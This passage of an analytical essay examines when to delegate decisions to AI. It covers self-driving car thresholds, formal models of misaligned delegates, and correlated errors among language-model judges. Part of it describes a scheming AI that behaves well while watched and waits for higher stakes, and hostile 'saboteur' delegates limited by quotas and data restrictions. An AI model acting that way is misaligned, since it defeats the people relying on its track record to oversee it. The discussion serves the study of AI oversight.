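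Kalra also qualified her recommendation of the permissive rule. She thought a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and that the right standard probably lay between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. Groves told the Chronicle that the technology might be "put on ice for 20 years", the same length as the delay in RAND's second scenario. An early launch could then cause the delay it was supposed to avoid. The model also left out terrorists hacking the cars, a rare event that could affect a whole fleet at once.

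Others object to the choice of alternatives. *Selling AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2019) argues that citing the lives self-driving cars would save draws attention away from other ways to reduce road deaths. One is the "Safe System" approach, which relies on roundabouts, barriers, lower speeds and roads designed to make drivers' mistakes less deadly. After Minnesota adopted it, the article reports, road deaths there fell by 40% over ten years. That drop is weak evidence by itself, because other things also changed in those years. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) puts the money bet on self-driving cars at more than $100 billion. RAND's model lets users assume that ordinary driving becomes safer, but the study compared only launch dates for self-driving cars, so it could not show that they were the best way to save those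 lives.

Kalra's husband ran Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, when the study came out. RAND disclosed this and stated that neither he nor his companies had influenced the study.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

The calculations so far need a figure for how often each kind of error happens. Suppose that the AI system's grave errors in the earlier example are too rare for anyone to have measured their frequency, and experts can say only that they happen in between 0 and 0.15% of cases. The AI's expected loss is then between 0.02 and 0.17 per case, while the person's is still 0.10, so whether to delegate depends on the decision rule.

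| Rule | Person | AI | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss, if every rate in the range is equally likely | 0.10 | 0.095 | AI |
| Lowest expected loss at the worst rate in the range | 0.10 | 0.17 | Person |
| Least bad outcome in a single case | 1 | 100 | Person |
| Smallest possible regret | 0.08 | 0.07 | AI |

Regret here means the extra expected loss from picking the wrong option. If the AI turns out to make no grave errors, a hospital that kept the person has a regret of 0.08 per case. If the AI's grave-error rate turns out to be 0.15%, a hospital that chose the AI has a regret of 0.07 per case.

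The expected-value answer depends on treating all the rates as equally likely, which nothing in the example supports. Someone whose best guess was 0.09% instead of 0.075% would choose the person. Planning for the worst rate avoids that guess, but somebody still has to set the upper limit of the range. If that limit were 0.07%, planning for the worst rate would also favor the AI.

The rule of judging each option only by its worst single outcome requires no probabilities, but this is also a weakness, because it would rule out the AI even if grave errors happened only once in a billion cases. Describing the fallback in more detail can also reverse the decision. For the hospital with a fallback worth −40, delegating could lead to a loss of 90, so the rule favors refusing even if the software is right 99% of the time. But if that −40 is an average, from a 40% chance of losing 100 and a 60% chance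 of losing nothing, the fallback's worst outcome is −100, and the rule favors delegating even to software that is nearly always wrong.

Precaution usually puts the burden of proof on the AI. The hospital keeps the person until someone shows that the AI's rate of grave errors is low enough, in this example below 0.08%. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 3,750 cases without a grave error. If the AI's true rate were 0.04%, its expected loss would be 0.06, clearly better than the person's, but it would fail this test nearly four times in five.

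A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market policy institute, argues in general terms that if regulators try to plan for every worst case, many of the best cases will never happen, and that people tend not to notice benefits they never received. This is a fair objection to permanent precaution, but it has less force when testing can continue while the person keeps working. In the example, wrongly rejecting the better AI means a loss of 0.04 per case for as long as the hospital goes without it, and further testing can correct the mistake. Wrongly accepting a new option that could do irreversible harm may leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

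Koopman's *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* proposes replacing the single total of harm with several minimum requirements. Self-driving cars should do no more harm overall than comparable human-driven ones, but they should also obey the rules of the road and not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group. Koopman imagines a country where self-driving cars cut road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. His requirements would rule out these cars even though they reduce total deaths. Once cars meet all the requirements, he sees no reason to hold out for perfection.

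He admits that the case is extreme and that his approach might save fewer lives at first. Taken literally, his approach would mean rejecting a technology that saved 30,000 people a year. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* similarly suggests that society might reject a fall in total deaths if more cyclists died, or if the remaining risk were particularly frightening. A principal who agrees can give those deaths more weight in the expected-loss calculation, or refuse to trade them against other deaths. Either way, she has to decide what counts as a loss before she can say how reliable the delegate must be, and the delegate may count losses differently.

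## When the delegate's beliefs, values and powers differ from ours

The threshold formula summarises what the principal knows about the delegate in one number, the probability that it will perform well. That probability can be low for different reasons. A financial adviser may misjudge the market, or he may judge it well but recommend the fund that pays him the highest commission. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) separates three features of a delegate. Its *accuracy* is how close its beliefs are to the truth, its *value alignment* is how closely its aims match the principal's, and its *reach* is the set of decisions and actions open to it, which may differ from those open to the principal.

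They find that a principal who is willing to hand over any decision must agree with the delegate almost completely, but that a principal can gain from handing over only one kind of decision even if the delegate's values are noticeably different. People already do this when they use an adviser who knows more than they do, even though they would rather not pay his fees.

### Total trust

Suppose the delegate wants the same things as the principal and faces the same choices, and only their beliefs differ. The principal might be willing to delegate every decision if she would adopt the delegate's probabilities as her own on learning them. Philosophers call this condition *Reflection*. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why it is too strict. An expert may be unsure whether her own opinions are the ones that deserve deference. Anyone who learns that they are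 knows something the expert doesn't, and so can't simply copy her probabilities.

Dorst and colleagues propose a weaker condition, *total trust*. On learning that the delegate's estimate of a quantity is at least $t$, the principal's own estimate must also be at least $t$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X \mid \mathbb{E}(X) \ge t] \ge t \quad\text{for every quantity } X \text{ and every number } t.$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the principal's probabilities, $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ for her estimates and $\mathbb{E}(X)$ for the delegate's estimate of $X$, whatever that turns out to be. The condition also requires that, if she learns that the delegate's estimate is at most $t$, her own estimate of $X$ must be at most $t$.

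Their theorem is that the principal totally trusts the delegate if and only if, for every possible decision, she expects its choice to be at least as good as any option she could pick herself. Half of the proof shows that any failure of total trust produces a decision the principal would rather make herself. Suppose a program estimates how much a new scanner would save a hospital, and the hospital would expect to save only 8 if it learned that the estimate was at least 10. Now let the program choose between the scanner and a fixed payment just under 10. It picks the scanner whenever its estimate is at least 10, and in those cases the hospital expects 8 when it could have had nearly 10. The hospital would do better to take the payment every time.

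We can have total trust in a delegate with known faults. The blog post *Local Trust* describes a weather forecaster who is overconfident, so that when she says 75%, the listener should put the chance of rain at 70%. The listener may still do better to let her decide than to decide without her forecast. Suppose she says 10%, 75% and 90% equally often, and it rains on 5%, 70% and 95% of those days respectively. A bet costs 0.72 and pays 1 if it rains. Without a forecast, the chance of rain is about 57%, so the listener refuses the bet and earns nothing. The forecaster bets whenever she says 75% or 90%, and earns an average of 0.070 a day. A listener who heard the forecast and corrected for the overconfidence would bet only on the 90% days and earn 0.077. Total trust means that delegating is at least as good as deciding without the delegate's opinion, but using the delegate as an adviser may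 be better still.

In another way, the condition is very demanding. Dorst and colleagues give an example with three possible states of the world, in which the principal defers to an expert on the probability of every event and still expects to lose by delegating. A gamble pays 29 in the first state and loses 3 or 13 in the others. The expert would accept it under any opinion she might hold in the example, but the principal expects it to lose 0.26. Decisions depend on amounts as well as probabilities, so the principal must be willing to defer on amounts too. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (Molinari 2023) gives a new proof that total trust is equivalent to expecting the expert to be at least as accurate as oneself on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Error rate is only one such measure. An AI system that errs less often than a person but makes rare and very harmful mistakes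 would fail the test, because a hospital that knew the system's record would not defer to it about how much harm to expect.

### Handing over every decision, or only one kind

Herrmann and colleagues then let the delegate's values differ as well. Let $u$ be the principal's utility function, which says how much she values each outcome, and let $V_\omega$ be the delegate's in state $\omega$. Let $[\omega]$ be the information that the delegate has the particular beliefs and values it has in that state. They prove that the principal prefers to delegate every decision if and only if, for all options $a$ and $b$ and every state $\omega$,

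$$\text{if } \mathbb{E}_\pi[u(a)\mid[\omega]] > \mathbb{E}_\pi[u(b)\mid[\omega]], \text{ then } \mathbb{E}_\omega[V_\omega(a)] > \mathbb{E}_\omega[V_\omega(b)].$$

In words, once she knows exactly what the delegate believes and wants, it must share every preference she then has between two options.

A single remaining disagreement is enough to violate the condition. Suppose she knows the delegate's beliefs and values and still prefers $a$, while it prefers $b$. Someone could then construct a decision that offers $a$ and $b$ only when the delegate has those beliefs and values, and offers two identical options otherwise. The delegate would choose $b$, so she would expect to lose by letting it choose. The proof needs some technical assumptions, chiefly that the possible decisions include such constructions and that the delegate is certain of its own beliefs and values.

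The paper illustrates the difference between general and limited delegation with a bet on rain that costs $x$ and pays 1 if it rains. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely. The delegate's probability will be either 60% or 40%, and the principal considers it badly underconfident: she would be sure of rain if it said 60% and sure of no rain if it said 40%. The delegate takes the bet at any price below 0.40 and refuses it at any price above 0.60, as she would herself. Between those prices, it bets only when she would be sure of rain. At a price of 0.50, delegating is worth 0.25 on average, while deciding alone is worth nothing. Delegating a bet of this kind is therefore never worse for her than deciding alone, whatever the price.

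Yet the two still disagree at a price of 0.90, where the delegate refuses the bet even when it says 60%, although the principal would be certain of winning if she heard that. This doesn't matter for ordinary rain bets, because without hearing the delegate she would refuse at 0.90 too. But suppose someone offers the bet at 0.90 only on days when the delegate says 60%, and makes no offer on other days. She would gain 0.05 on average by accepting in advance, but the delegate would refuse, so she should keep that decision for herself.

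In the published version, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) make clear that the rain bet involves a disagreement in belief. Limited delegation can similarly protect against differences in values. A principal can let a delegate choose her bets even if he would give the winnings to a cause she dislikes, as long as he doesn't control the money.

The theorem does not measure how much the principal loses when a delegate's values differ from hers. A delegate that shared all of her values except for a slight preference for blue ambulances would fail the condition, though she might lose almost nothing by letting it decide everything. Another delegate might fail because it attached no value to human life. The theorem is a good reason to doubt any claim that an AI system is safe to use for every purpose, but to find out whether a particular difference in values is harmless or catastrophic, the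 principal has to look at the decisions the delegate will face.

### An informed delegate with a bias

The paper's main example involves a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal chance. Alice, the principal, receives the contents if someone opens the box and nothing if it stays shut. She knows only the three possible values, so she always opens it and earns 2 on average. Bob learns one value that the box does not hold. His values may also differ from hers, because opening the box may bring him an extra 4 or a personal loss of 3. This gain or loss applies only if he opens the box, since an amount he received either way would not affect his choice.

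| Value Bob rules out | Average of the other two | Bob with Alice's values | Bob with a bias of +4 | Bob with a bias of −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.5 | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| 3 | 1.5 | Opens | Opens | Leaves it |
| 8 | −1.0 | Leaves it | Opens | Leaves it |
| Alice's average payoff | | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.83 |

If Bob shares her values, his information raises her average from 2.00 to 2.33. If he has one of the two biases and she doesn't know which, her average is 1.92, slightly less than she would earn alone. She should therefore delegate if the chance that he shares her values is at least 20%. This threshold is low because a biased Bob still uses his information and wants the box to hold a large sum.

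Any bias between −1.5 and +1 would leave all of Bob's choices unchanged, so Alice would still earn 2.33. Misalignment harms her only if it reverses a decision he faces. A principal can therefore tolerate it when delegating a limited set of decisions, but not when delegating every possible decision, because even a tiny bias would make Bob wrongly open some box.

The required chance that Bob is aligned is much higher if the alternative is a saboteur who sees inside the box. The saboteur opens it only when it holds −5, so Alice loses 1.67 on average. An aligned Bob adds just 0.33 to what she earns alone, while the saboteur takes away 3.67, so she should delegate only if the chance of an aligned Bob is at least about 92%.

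The saboteur's knowledge accounts for part of this. If he had only Bob's information, the required chance would be 87.5%. But if the aligned Bob could also see inside the box, he would earn her 3.67, and a chance of about 69% would be enough even against a fully informed saboteur. Better information makes a hostile delegate more dangerous and a friendly one more useful, so knowing that a delegate is well informed is not enough to decide whether to delegate.

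These figures are average payoffs. Herrmann and colleagues use a score that adds up the delegate's errors and subtracts its gains. They make an arithmetic error in this example, giving Bob's gain as 32/12 when their table adds up to 43/12. Their advice that Alice should not delegate to a Bob who is certainly biased still holds after this correction. The score also counts an unopened winning box as a loss, although Alice gets zero from it. It can therefore rank the one who earns less above the one who earns more when Alice and Bob face different boxes.

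In the second example, the box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225, so Alice does best to leave it shut and earn nothing. Bob again rules out one wrong value, but charges $50. His choices earn her $22.92 on average before the fee, so hiring him costs her about $27. Herrmann and colleagues wrongly conclude that she should hire him because his aversion to risk protects her from the −$400. He isn't especially cautious, because he values a gain or loss by its square root, which shrinks the loss of $400 more than the gains. When he rules out the $25, he opens a box that loses $25 on average, which a Bob with Alice's values would leave shut. He would be worth hiring for a fee of less than $22.92, despite his different attitude to risk.

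### When the delegate can do more

Delegating can be worthwhile if the delegate has access to more options, even if he is no better informed. In the paper's third example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can get only three kinds of box. They hold −6, 3 or 9; −8, −4 or 12; and −10, 2 or 3. The first is worth opening, the second breaks even and she leaves the third shut, so she averages 0.67 per box. Bob can also get a box that holds 1, 2, 3 or 4 and a box that always holds 5. If all five kinds are equally common, he averages 1.90. Alice should delegate to him, and could pay him up to 1.23 per box and still do better than she would alone.

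Suppose instead that his two extra boxes each hold −60, 25 or 26, an average of −3. If Bob shares her values, he leaves them shut, so two in five of his decisions are worth nothing and his average drops to 0.40. She would do better to keep the decisions herself, even though they agree about everything. If he has a bias of +4, he opens all five kinds of box and she loses 1.13 on average. With the paper's two good boxes, she would average 1.57 despite the same bias, more than twice what she earns by deciding alone.

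Herrmann and colleagues note that an AI system may be capable of sophisticated manipulation, for example, which most people are not. They also expect such systems to face situations that people wouldn't, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. In theory, though surely only in rare cases, a difference in available options could justify delegating even to an enemy, if the enemy's worst option were better for the principal than the principal's own best option.

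The principal can often set a delegate's powers, unlike its values. A hospital can, for example, limit mammography software to labeling scans. The software might do more good if it could also order biopsies and decide how often each woman came back for screening. But the hospital could then no longer justify using it by the accuracy of its labels, because each new power adds decisions that the original comparison didn't cover.

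### Delegation in economics

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager who signs whatever her better-informed deputy proposes has only formal authority. They argue that giving the deputy more real authority encourages his initiative but reduces the manager's control.

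Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. A manager has a 50% chance of finding a good project herself. Her deputy finds a project he likes 40% of the time if she can overrule him and 80% of the time if she can't, because he works harder when he expects to get his way. If 80% of the projects he likes are also good for her, she ends up with a good project 66% of the time if she keeps the final say and 74% of the time if she gives it up. If only half of them are good for her, the figures are 60% and 50%, so she should keep the final say. *Incomplete Contracts and the Internal Organization of Firms* (Aghion, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2013), a survey of research on firms, reports that agreement in preferences, for which researchers use trust as a proxy, helps to explain how much firms delegate.

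Software doesn't usually try harder when nobody can overrule it, so this reason for delegating may not apply to AI. But the distinction between formal and real authority still applies. A doctor who must approve every AI reading but has no time to look at the scans keeps only formal authority.

Wouter Dessein's 2002 model, which Herrmann and colleagues also cite, compares letting a biased expert decide with only asking for his advice. Suppose that the right budget for a project is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that the expert knows the right figure but wants to spend 10 more. If the principal lets him decide, every budget is 10 too high, and the average squared error is 100. If she instead asks for his figure and subtracts 10, he will learn to add 20. At best he will give her a rough message, such as whether the right figure is above or below 30, and her average squared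 error is then about 308. If she ignores him and always chooses 50, it is about 833. So she should let him decide, even though she knows he will overspend. Delegating is better than ignoring him as long as his bias is below about 29.

By this result, advice is not always the safer way to use an expert we don't fully trust. But the result assumes that the principal knows how large the bias is, which Herrmann and colleagues consider unrealistic for AI. It also assumes that the expert differs from the principal only in wanting a slightly larger budget.

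The working paper *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) drops both assumptions. Its AI either fully shares the designer's aims or fully opposes them, and the designer doesn't know which. The AI chooses which patients receive a treatment that is worth 1 to a patient who benefits and −1 to one who doesn't. The designer knows what share of each age group would benefit and sets the share that the AI may treat. The AI sees further data and picks the individuals.

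In one of their age groups, 70% of patients would benefit from treatment. Without the AI, the designer treats everyone, which is worth 0.40 per patient. With the AI, the designer fixes the treatment rate at 70%. If the data predict perfectly who will benefit, a friendly AI treats exactly those patients, which is worth 0.70. A hostile AI treats the 30% who won't benefit, but to reach 70% it must also treat another 40% who will, so the result is worth 0.10. Compared with treating everyone, the designer could therefore gain 0.30 or lose 0.30. Fudenberg and Liang prove that this symmetry holds in every group if nothing limits what the data might show: any improvement in the best case comes with an equal loss in the worst case. The designer should therefore ignore the AI if they give the worst case more than half the weight, and rely on it fully if they give it less.

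The fixed treatment rate limits the harm a hostile AI can do. Without it, a hostile AI would treat only the patients who won't benefit. If the weights are probabilities, the designer would need the AI to be friendly with 70% probability instead of 50%. For patients over 75, of whom only 10% would benefit, the required probability without the quota is 90%. A quota would help Alice less. If she made Bob open two-thirds of the boxes, as an aligned Bob does anyway, a saboteur would have to open the boxes holding 3 as well as those holding −5, but the required probability would fall only from about 92% to 89%.

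The designer can also limit what the AI sees. Suppose 40% of a group would benefit from a treatment. With full data, the best case is 0.40 and the worst is −0.40. If the data could identify patients who are certain to benefit, but could never put anyone's chance below 20%, the best case would be 0.25 and the worst −0.15. The AI would then need only a 37.5% chance of being friendly. Fudenberg and Liang show that this kind of limit is right for groups in which the treatment usually fails. Where it usually works, the designer should instead allow data that identify patients it won't help and limit data that identify patients it will. The designer should also rely on the AI first in groups where about half would benefit, since the group average gives the least guidance there.

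Real systems are unlikely to be wholly friendly or wholly hostile, and Fudenberg and Liang suggest partial alignment as a topic for later work. Even so, their model shows that a designer can sometimes make an AI system safer to use without learning more about its aims.

### Where the models may fail

All of these models assume that the delegate has consistent beliefs and preferences. Herrmann and colleagues admit that systems based on neural networks may not, because their preferences can be circular or change with the context. They argue that if general delegation needs near-perfect alignment even when both parties are rational and easy to understand, it can only be harder with opaque systems. That is a reasonable defence of the warning about general delegation, but it does not support the more encouraging result about limited delegation. For example, if Bob's bias were 0 while Alice tested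 him and +4 afterwards, her estimate of what he earns would be wrong.

The principal may not have definite beliefs either. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a rational decision-maker expect to do worse. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, notes that Good's theorem fails for people whose probabilities are imprecise, though he argues that they can still rationally defer to their better-informed selves. If Alice can say only that the chance of a saboteur is between 5% and 15%, delegating could be worth either more or less than the 2.00 she earns alone. Her choice then depends on her decision rule, as it did with the AI system whose rate of grave errors nobody had measured.

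She also needs to know what the delegate might do. To value Bob's extra boxes, Alice has to know what they contain and how often he gets them. With a very capable AI system, the most important new options may be ones that no person has thought of, so the principal may have the least information about reach in the cases where it matters most.

The examples so far are also one-off choices, and someone who delegates repeatedly can learn from the results. Herrmann and colleagues simulated a principal who tries both options repeatedly, and she tended to settle on the better one. This may take a long time, because payoffs vary so much from box to box that Alice would have to see about 800 of Bob's boxes to tell an average of 2.33 from her own 2.00. She could learn faster by counting how often he opens them, because he opens two-thirds of them if he shares her values, all of them if he has a bias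 of +4, and one-third if he has a bias of −3. Herrmann and colleagues accept that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

Learning of this kind works only if the delegate isn't trying to influence what the principal believes about it. In the models, the delegate's beliefs and values are facts about the world and its behaviour follows from them, but a scheming system could choose its behaviour to appear aligned. A good record lowers the probability of sabotage only to the extent that a saboteur would have been less likely to produce it. Suppose Alice thinks there is an 8% chance that Bob is a saboteur, and watches him handle 1,000 boxes perfectly. If a saboteur would have behaved in the same way while she was watching, the chance is still 8%, and a saboteur could then wait for a box with stakes a thousand times higher.

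## Comparing reliability without a better judge

The comparative argument depends on knowing that the AI errs less than the other deciders. To know that, the principal seems to need someone who can tell which answers are wrong, but she turned to the argument because she had nobody like that. A hospital that could spot every wrong reading, for example, would correct them all, so it would hardly matter who had made them.

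In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who is pretending to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree when she knows too little to judge the issue herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

- the arguments that each expert gives;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals by people qualified to judge experts, including credentials;
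- signs of interests or biases;
- past track records.

### What survives when the expert is an AI

A novice usually can't judge experts' premises, but she may notice that only one of two experts answers every objection. Goldman counts this as some evidence of expertise, though he warns that quick, smooth replies may only reflect practice at debating. The warning applies more strongly to language models, because they write fluently whether or not they are right, and developers often train them on judgements about which of two replies is better.

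Credentials are also weaker evidence about software than about people. A medical degree is good evidence about a doctor partly because people who can pass the exams usually have other abilities that the exams don't test. We can't assume this of software. The chest X-ray tools, for example, did well on medical benchmarks without seeing any images.

A source's interests still affect how much to trust it. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A hospital should discount a vendor's own accuracy figures for the same reason.

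Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. She can check some answers that she couldn't have worked out herself, because a question that is too hard for her today may be easy later. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can tell when it starts working again.

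Track records are easier to get for software than for people. A juror can't test an expert witness, but a hospital can test a program on thousands of old scans with known outcomes, as long as the vendor didn't train the program on them.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether novices can reliably improve their judgements by assessing experts in this way. Goldman is only moderately hopeful that they can. He also says that an expert must know a substantial body of truths, so being right slightly more often than everyone else is not enough. An AI could therefore be more reliable than every alternative and still not be an expert in his sense.

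### Who marks the answers

A principal with no one else to grade a system might ask it to grade itself. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver who does something similar with a fuel gauge she has never tested. Each day she reads the gauge, believes it, and notes that it was right. After ten days with no recorded errors, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. *Bootstrap and rollback* (Kallestrup 2012) explains that Vogel and Stewart Cohen saw this "bootstrapping" as a consequence of the view that people can gain knowledge from a reliable source before they know it is reliable. Kallestrup argues that recent attempts to accept this consequence fail.

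William Alston was more tolerant of circular arguments, because people can't check their senses without using them. *Why Worry About Epistemic Circularity?* sets out the usual argument that someone's senses are generally accurate because various things they indicated were true. The person knows those things were true only by using the senses again. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston held that such an argument can still justify its conclusion, as long as people can be justified in believing what they see without first being justified in thinking sight is reliable.

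Even if Alston is right, this does not help anyone choose between two sources. The driver's method gives a good gauge and a broken one the same perfect record. Similarly, a hospital that let its doctors and its software each grade their own readings would find no mistakes by either.

Self-marking can reveal some errors, though. If a system answers two differently worded versions of each yes-or-no question and contradicts itself on 10% of the questions, at least 5% of its answers must be wrong, because one answer in each contradictory pair is wrong. A system that never contradicts itself may still be wrong, since it could give the same wrong answer both times.

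Most evaluators instead mark an AI against people's answers, which serve as the *reference standard*. Suppose that experts get 90% of yes-or-no questions right, the AI gets 95% right, and their errors are independent. Both will be right on 85.5% of the questions and both wrong on 0.5%, so they will agree on 86%. An evaluator who treats the experts' answers as correct will conclude that the AI is 86% accurate, and so worse than the experts. Even a perfect AI would score 90%, less than the 100% scored by a system that copied the experts' answers, including their mistakes.

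An evaluator who knows the experts' accuracy $q$ can correct the AI's score $a$ to find its true accuracy $p$:

$$p = \frac{a - (1-q)}{2q - 1} = \frac{0.86 - 0.10}{0.80} = 0.95 .$$

The correction works only if the AI's errors are independent of the experts'. Otherwise, an AI that scores 86% could be anywhere from 76% to 96% accurate. Its accuracy is 76% if it makes all of the experts' mistakes and others of its own, and 96% if it makes none of theirs.

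Shared mistakes can also cause the candidates to be ranked in the wrong order. Suppose a second expert is 90% accurate and makes six of every ten mistakes the first expert makes. The two experts will agree on 92% of the questions, so the second will look better than the AI even though he errs twice as often.

The answer keys of published tests contain errors too. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions, from a test of more than 12,000, on which all 37 of its language models were marked wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and the paper attributes this sort of agreement to flaws in the test.

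### Working out accuracy from agreement

If the reference standard is just another fallible judge, one option is to drop it and look only at how often the judges agree. Goldman's analysis explains when agreement is evidence. Let $H$ be a claim, and let $X$ and $Y$ be the events that two experts endorse it. Learning that both endorse it multiplies the odds of $H$ by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)} .$$

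The second fraction is the second expert's contribution. If both experts are right 90% of the time and err independently, each fraction is 9, and even odds become 81 to 1. If the second expert just repeats the first, the second fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1, no matter how many more people repeat the claim. Someone who repeats the first expert's claim 80% of the time, whether it is true or false, also leaves the odds unchanged.

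In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. For example, a follower may be good at choosing whom to follow, and then his loyalty is some evidence that his leader is reliable. If twenty hospitals each test the same software and then buy it, that is better evidence that the software is reliable than if only one does, even though it gives them all the same readings.

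When errors are independent, agreement can even show how accurate each judge is, with no correct answers to compare them against. Suppose that three judges answer the same yes-or-no questions. The first and second agree on 86% of them, the first and third on 77%, and the second and third on 74%. For a judge with accuracy $p$, let $c = 2p - 1$, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Two judges then agree with probability $(1 + c_1 c_2)/2$, so the three agreement rates give

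$$c_1c_2 = 0.72, \quad c_1c_3 = 0.54, \quad c_2c_3 = 0.48 .$$

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves

$$c_1^2 = \frac{0.72 \times 0.54}{0.48} = 0.81 .$$

So $c_1$ is 0.9 and the first judge is 95% accurate. The same method puts the others at 90% and 80%.

Dawid and Skene published a more general method in 1979, which works even when a judge makes one kind of error more often than another. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two medical tests can be enough to estimate the tests' error rates if doctors use them on two groups of patients with different rates of disease.

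The simple version assumes that each judge errs equally often whether the right answer is yes or no. It also assumes that the judges do better than chance, because judges who were right 5%, 10% and 20% of the time would agree with each other as often as judges who were right 95%, 90% and 80% of the time.

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that errors are independent. Suppose two AI systems are each 80% accurate but make most of their mistakes together, so they agree on 92% of questions. Suppose also that a doctor is 90% accurate, makes errors independently of the systems, and agrees with each of them on 74% of questions. The method would then estimate that the systems are 96% accurate and the doctor 76%. It counts the systems' agreement as evidence of accuracy even when they share a mistake, so disagreeing with them lowers the doctor's estimated accuracy.

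With three judges, the agreement rates would not reveal the problem. A fourth judge can expose some inconsistencies, but not if all four share their mistakes equally. If each pair of judges agreed on 92% of questions, all four would be rated 96% accurate, even if each were only 80% accurate.

### How far AI judges share their mistakes

Developers already use panels of language models to judge the output of other models, so researchers have measured how often the judges err together. They often convert the average correlation between judges' errors, $\rho$, into an effective number of independent judges:

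$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} .$$

If $\rho$ is 0, ten judges count as ten. If $\rho$ is 1, they count as one.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges had erred independently, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges who all agreed would almost never have been wrong. Dawid and Skene's method and weighted voting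 closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions. But other tests have similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, yet a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

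More capable models may share more of their mistakes, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found in a comparison of hundreds of models. Two of them, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any link between the models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. When they compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers, similarity rose with accuracy. Accurate models often agree simply because they are both right, so the researchers measured similarity by how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. For example, two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them if they erred independently. If they agree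 on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The study used multiple-choice tests and could not establish the cause of the trend.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested much newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two replies was better, and each matched the reference answer on 91–93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The researchers also made ten judges by prompting each of five smaller models in two ways. Those judges' errors had a correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Using different companies' models did not help much, because their errors were about as correlated as those of three judges from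 Google.

Errors in the reference answers could produce some of this correlation. Suppose that 4% of the reference answers are wrong and that two judges each make independent mistakes on 4% of the pairs. Both judges will seem to err whenever they correctly reject a wrong reference answer, and their errors will appear to have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that changing up to 10% of the reference answers at random barely affected the correlation among the ten judges made from smaller models. But those judges err so often that a few wrong reference answers make little difference. For judges that are more than 90% accurate, wrong reference answers could account for a large share of the apparent errors.

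If the judges share real mistakes, their agreement makes them look more reliable to a principal than they are. If the reference answers are wrong, the judges' scores understate their reliability. The correlation alone can't show which explanation is true, so someone has to examine the cases in which the judges unanimously reject the reference answer.

Combining different kinds of judge can make a panel's errors more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the smaller models, and adding five smaller models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, because the smaller models are less accurate. Judges with different designs can also make the same errors. *Decision Models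 vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised kind of AI judge.

### Using a model to judge a better one

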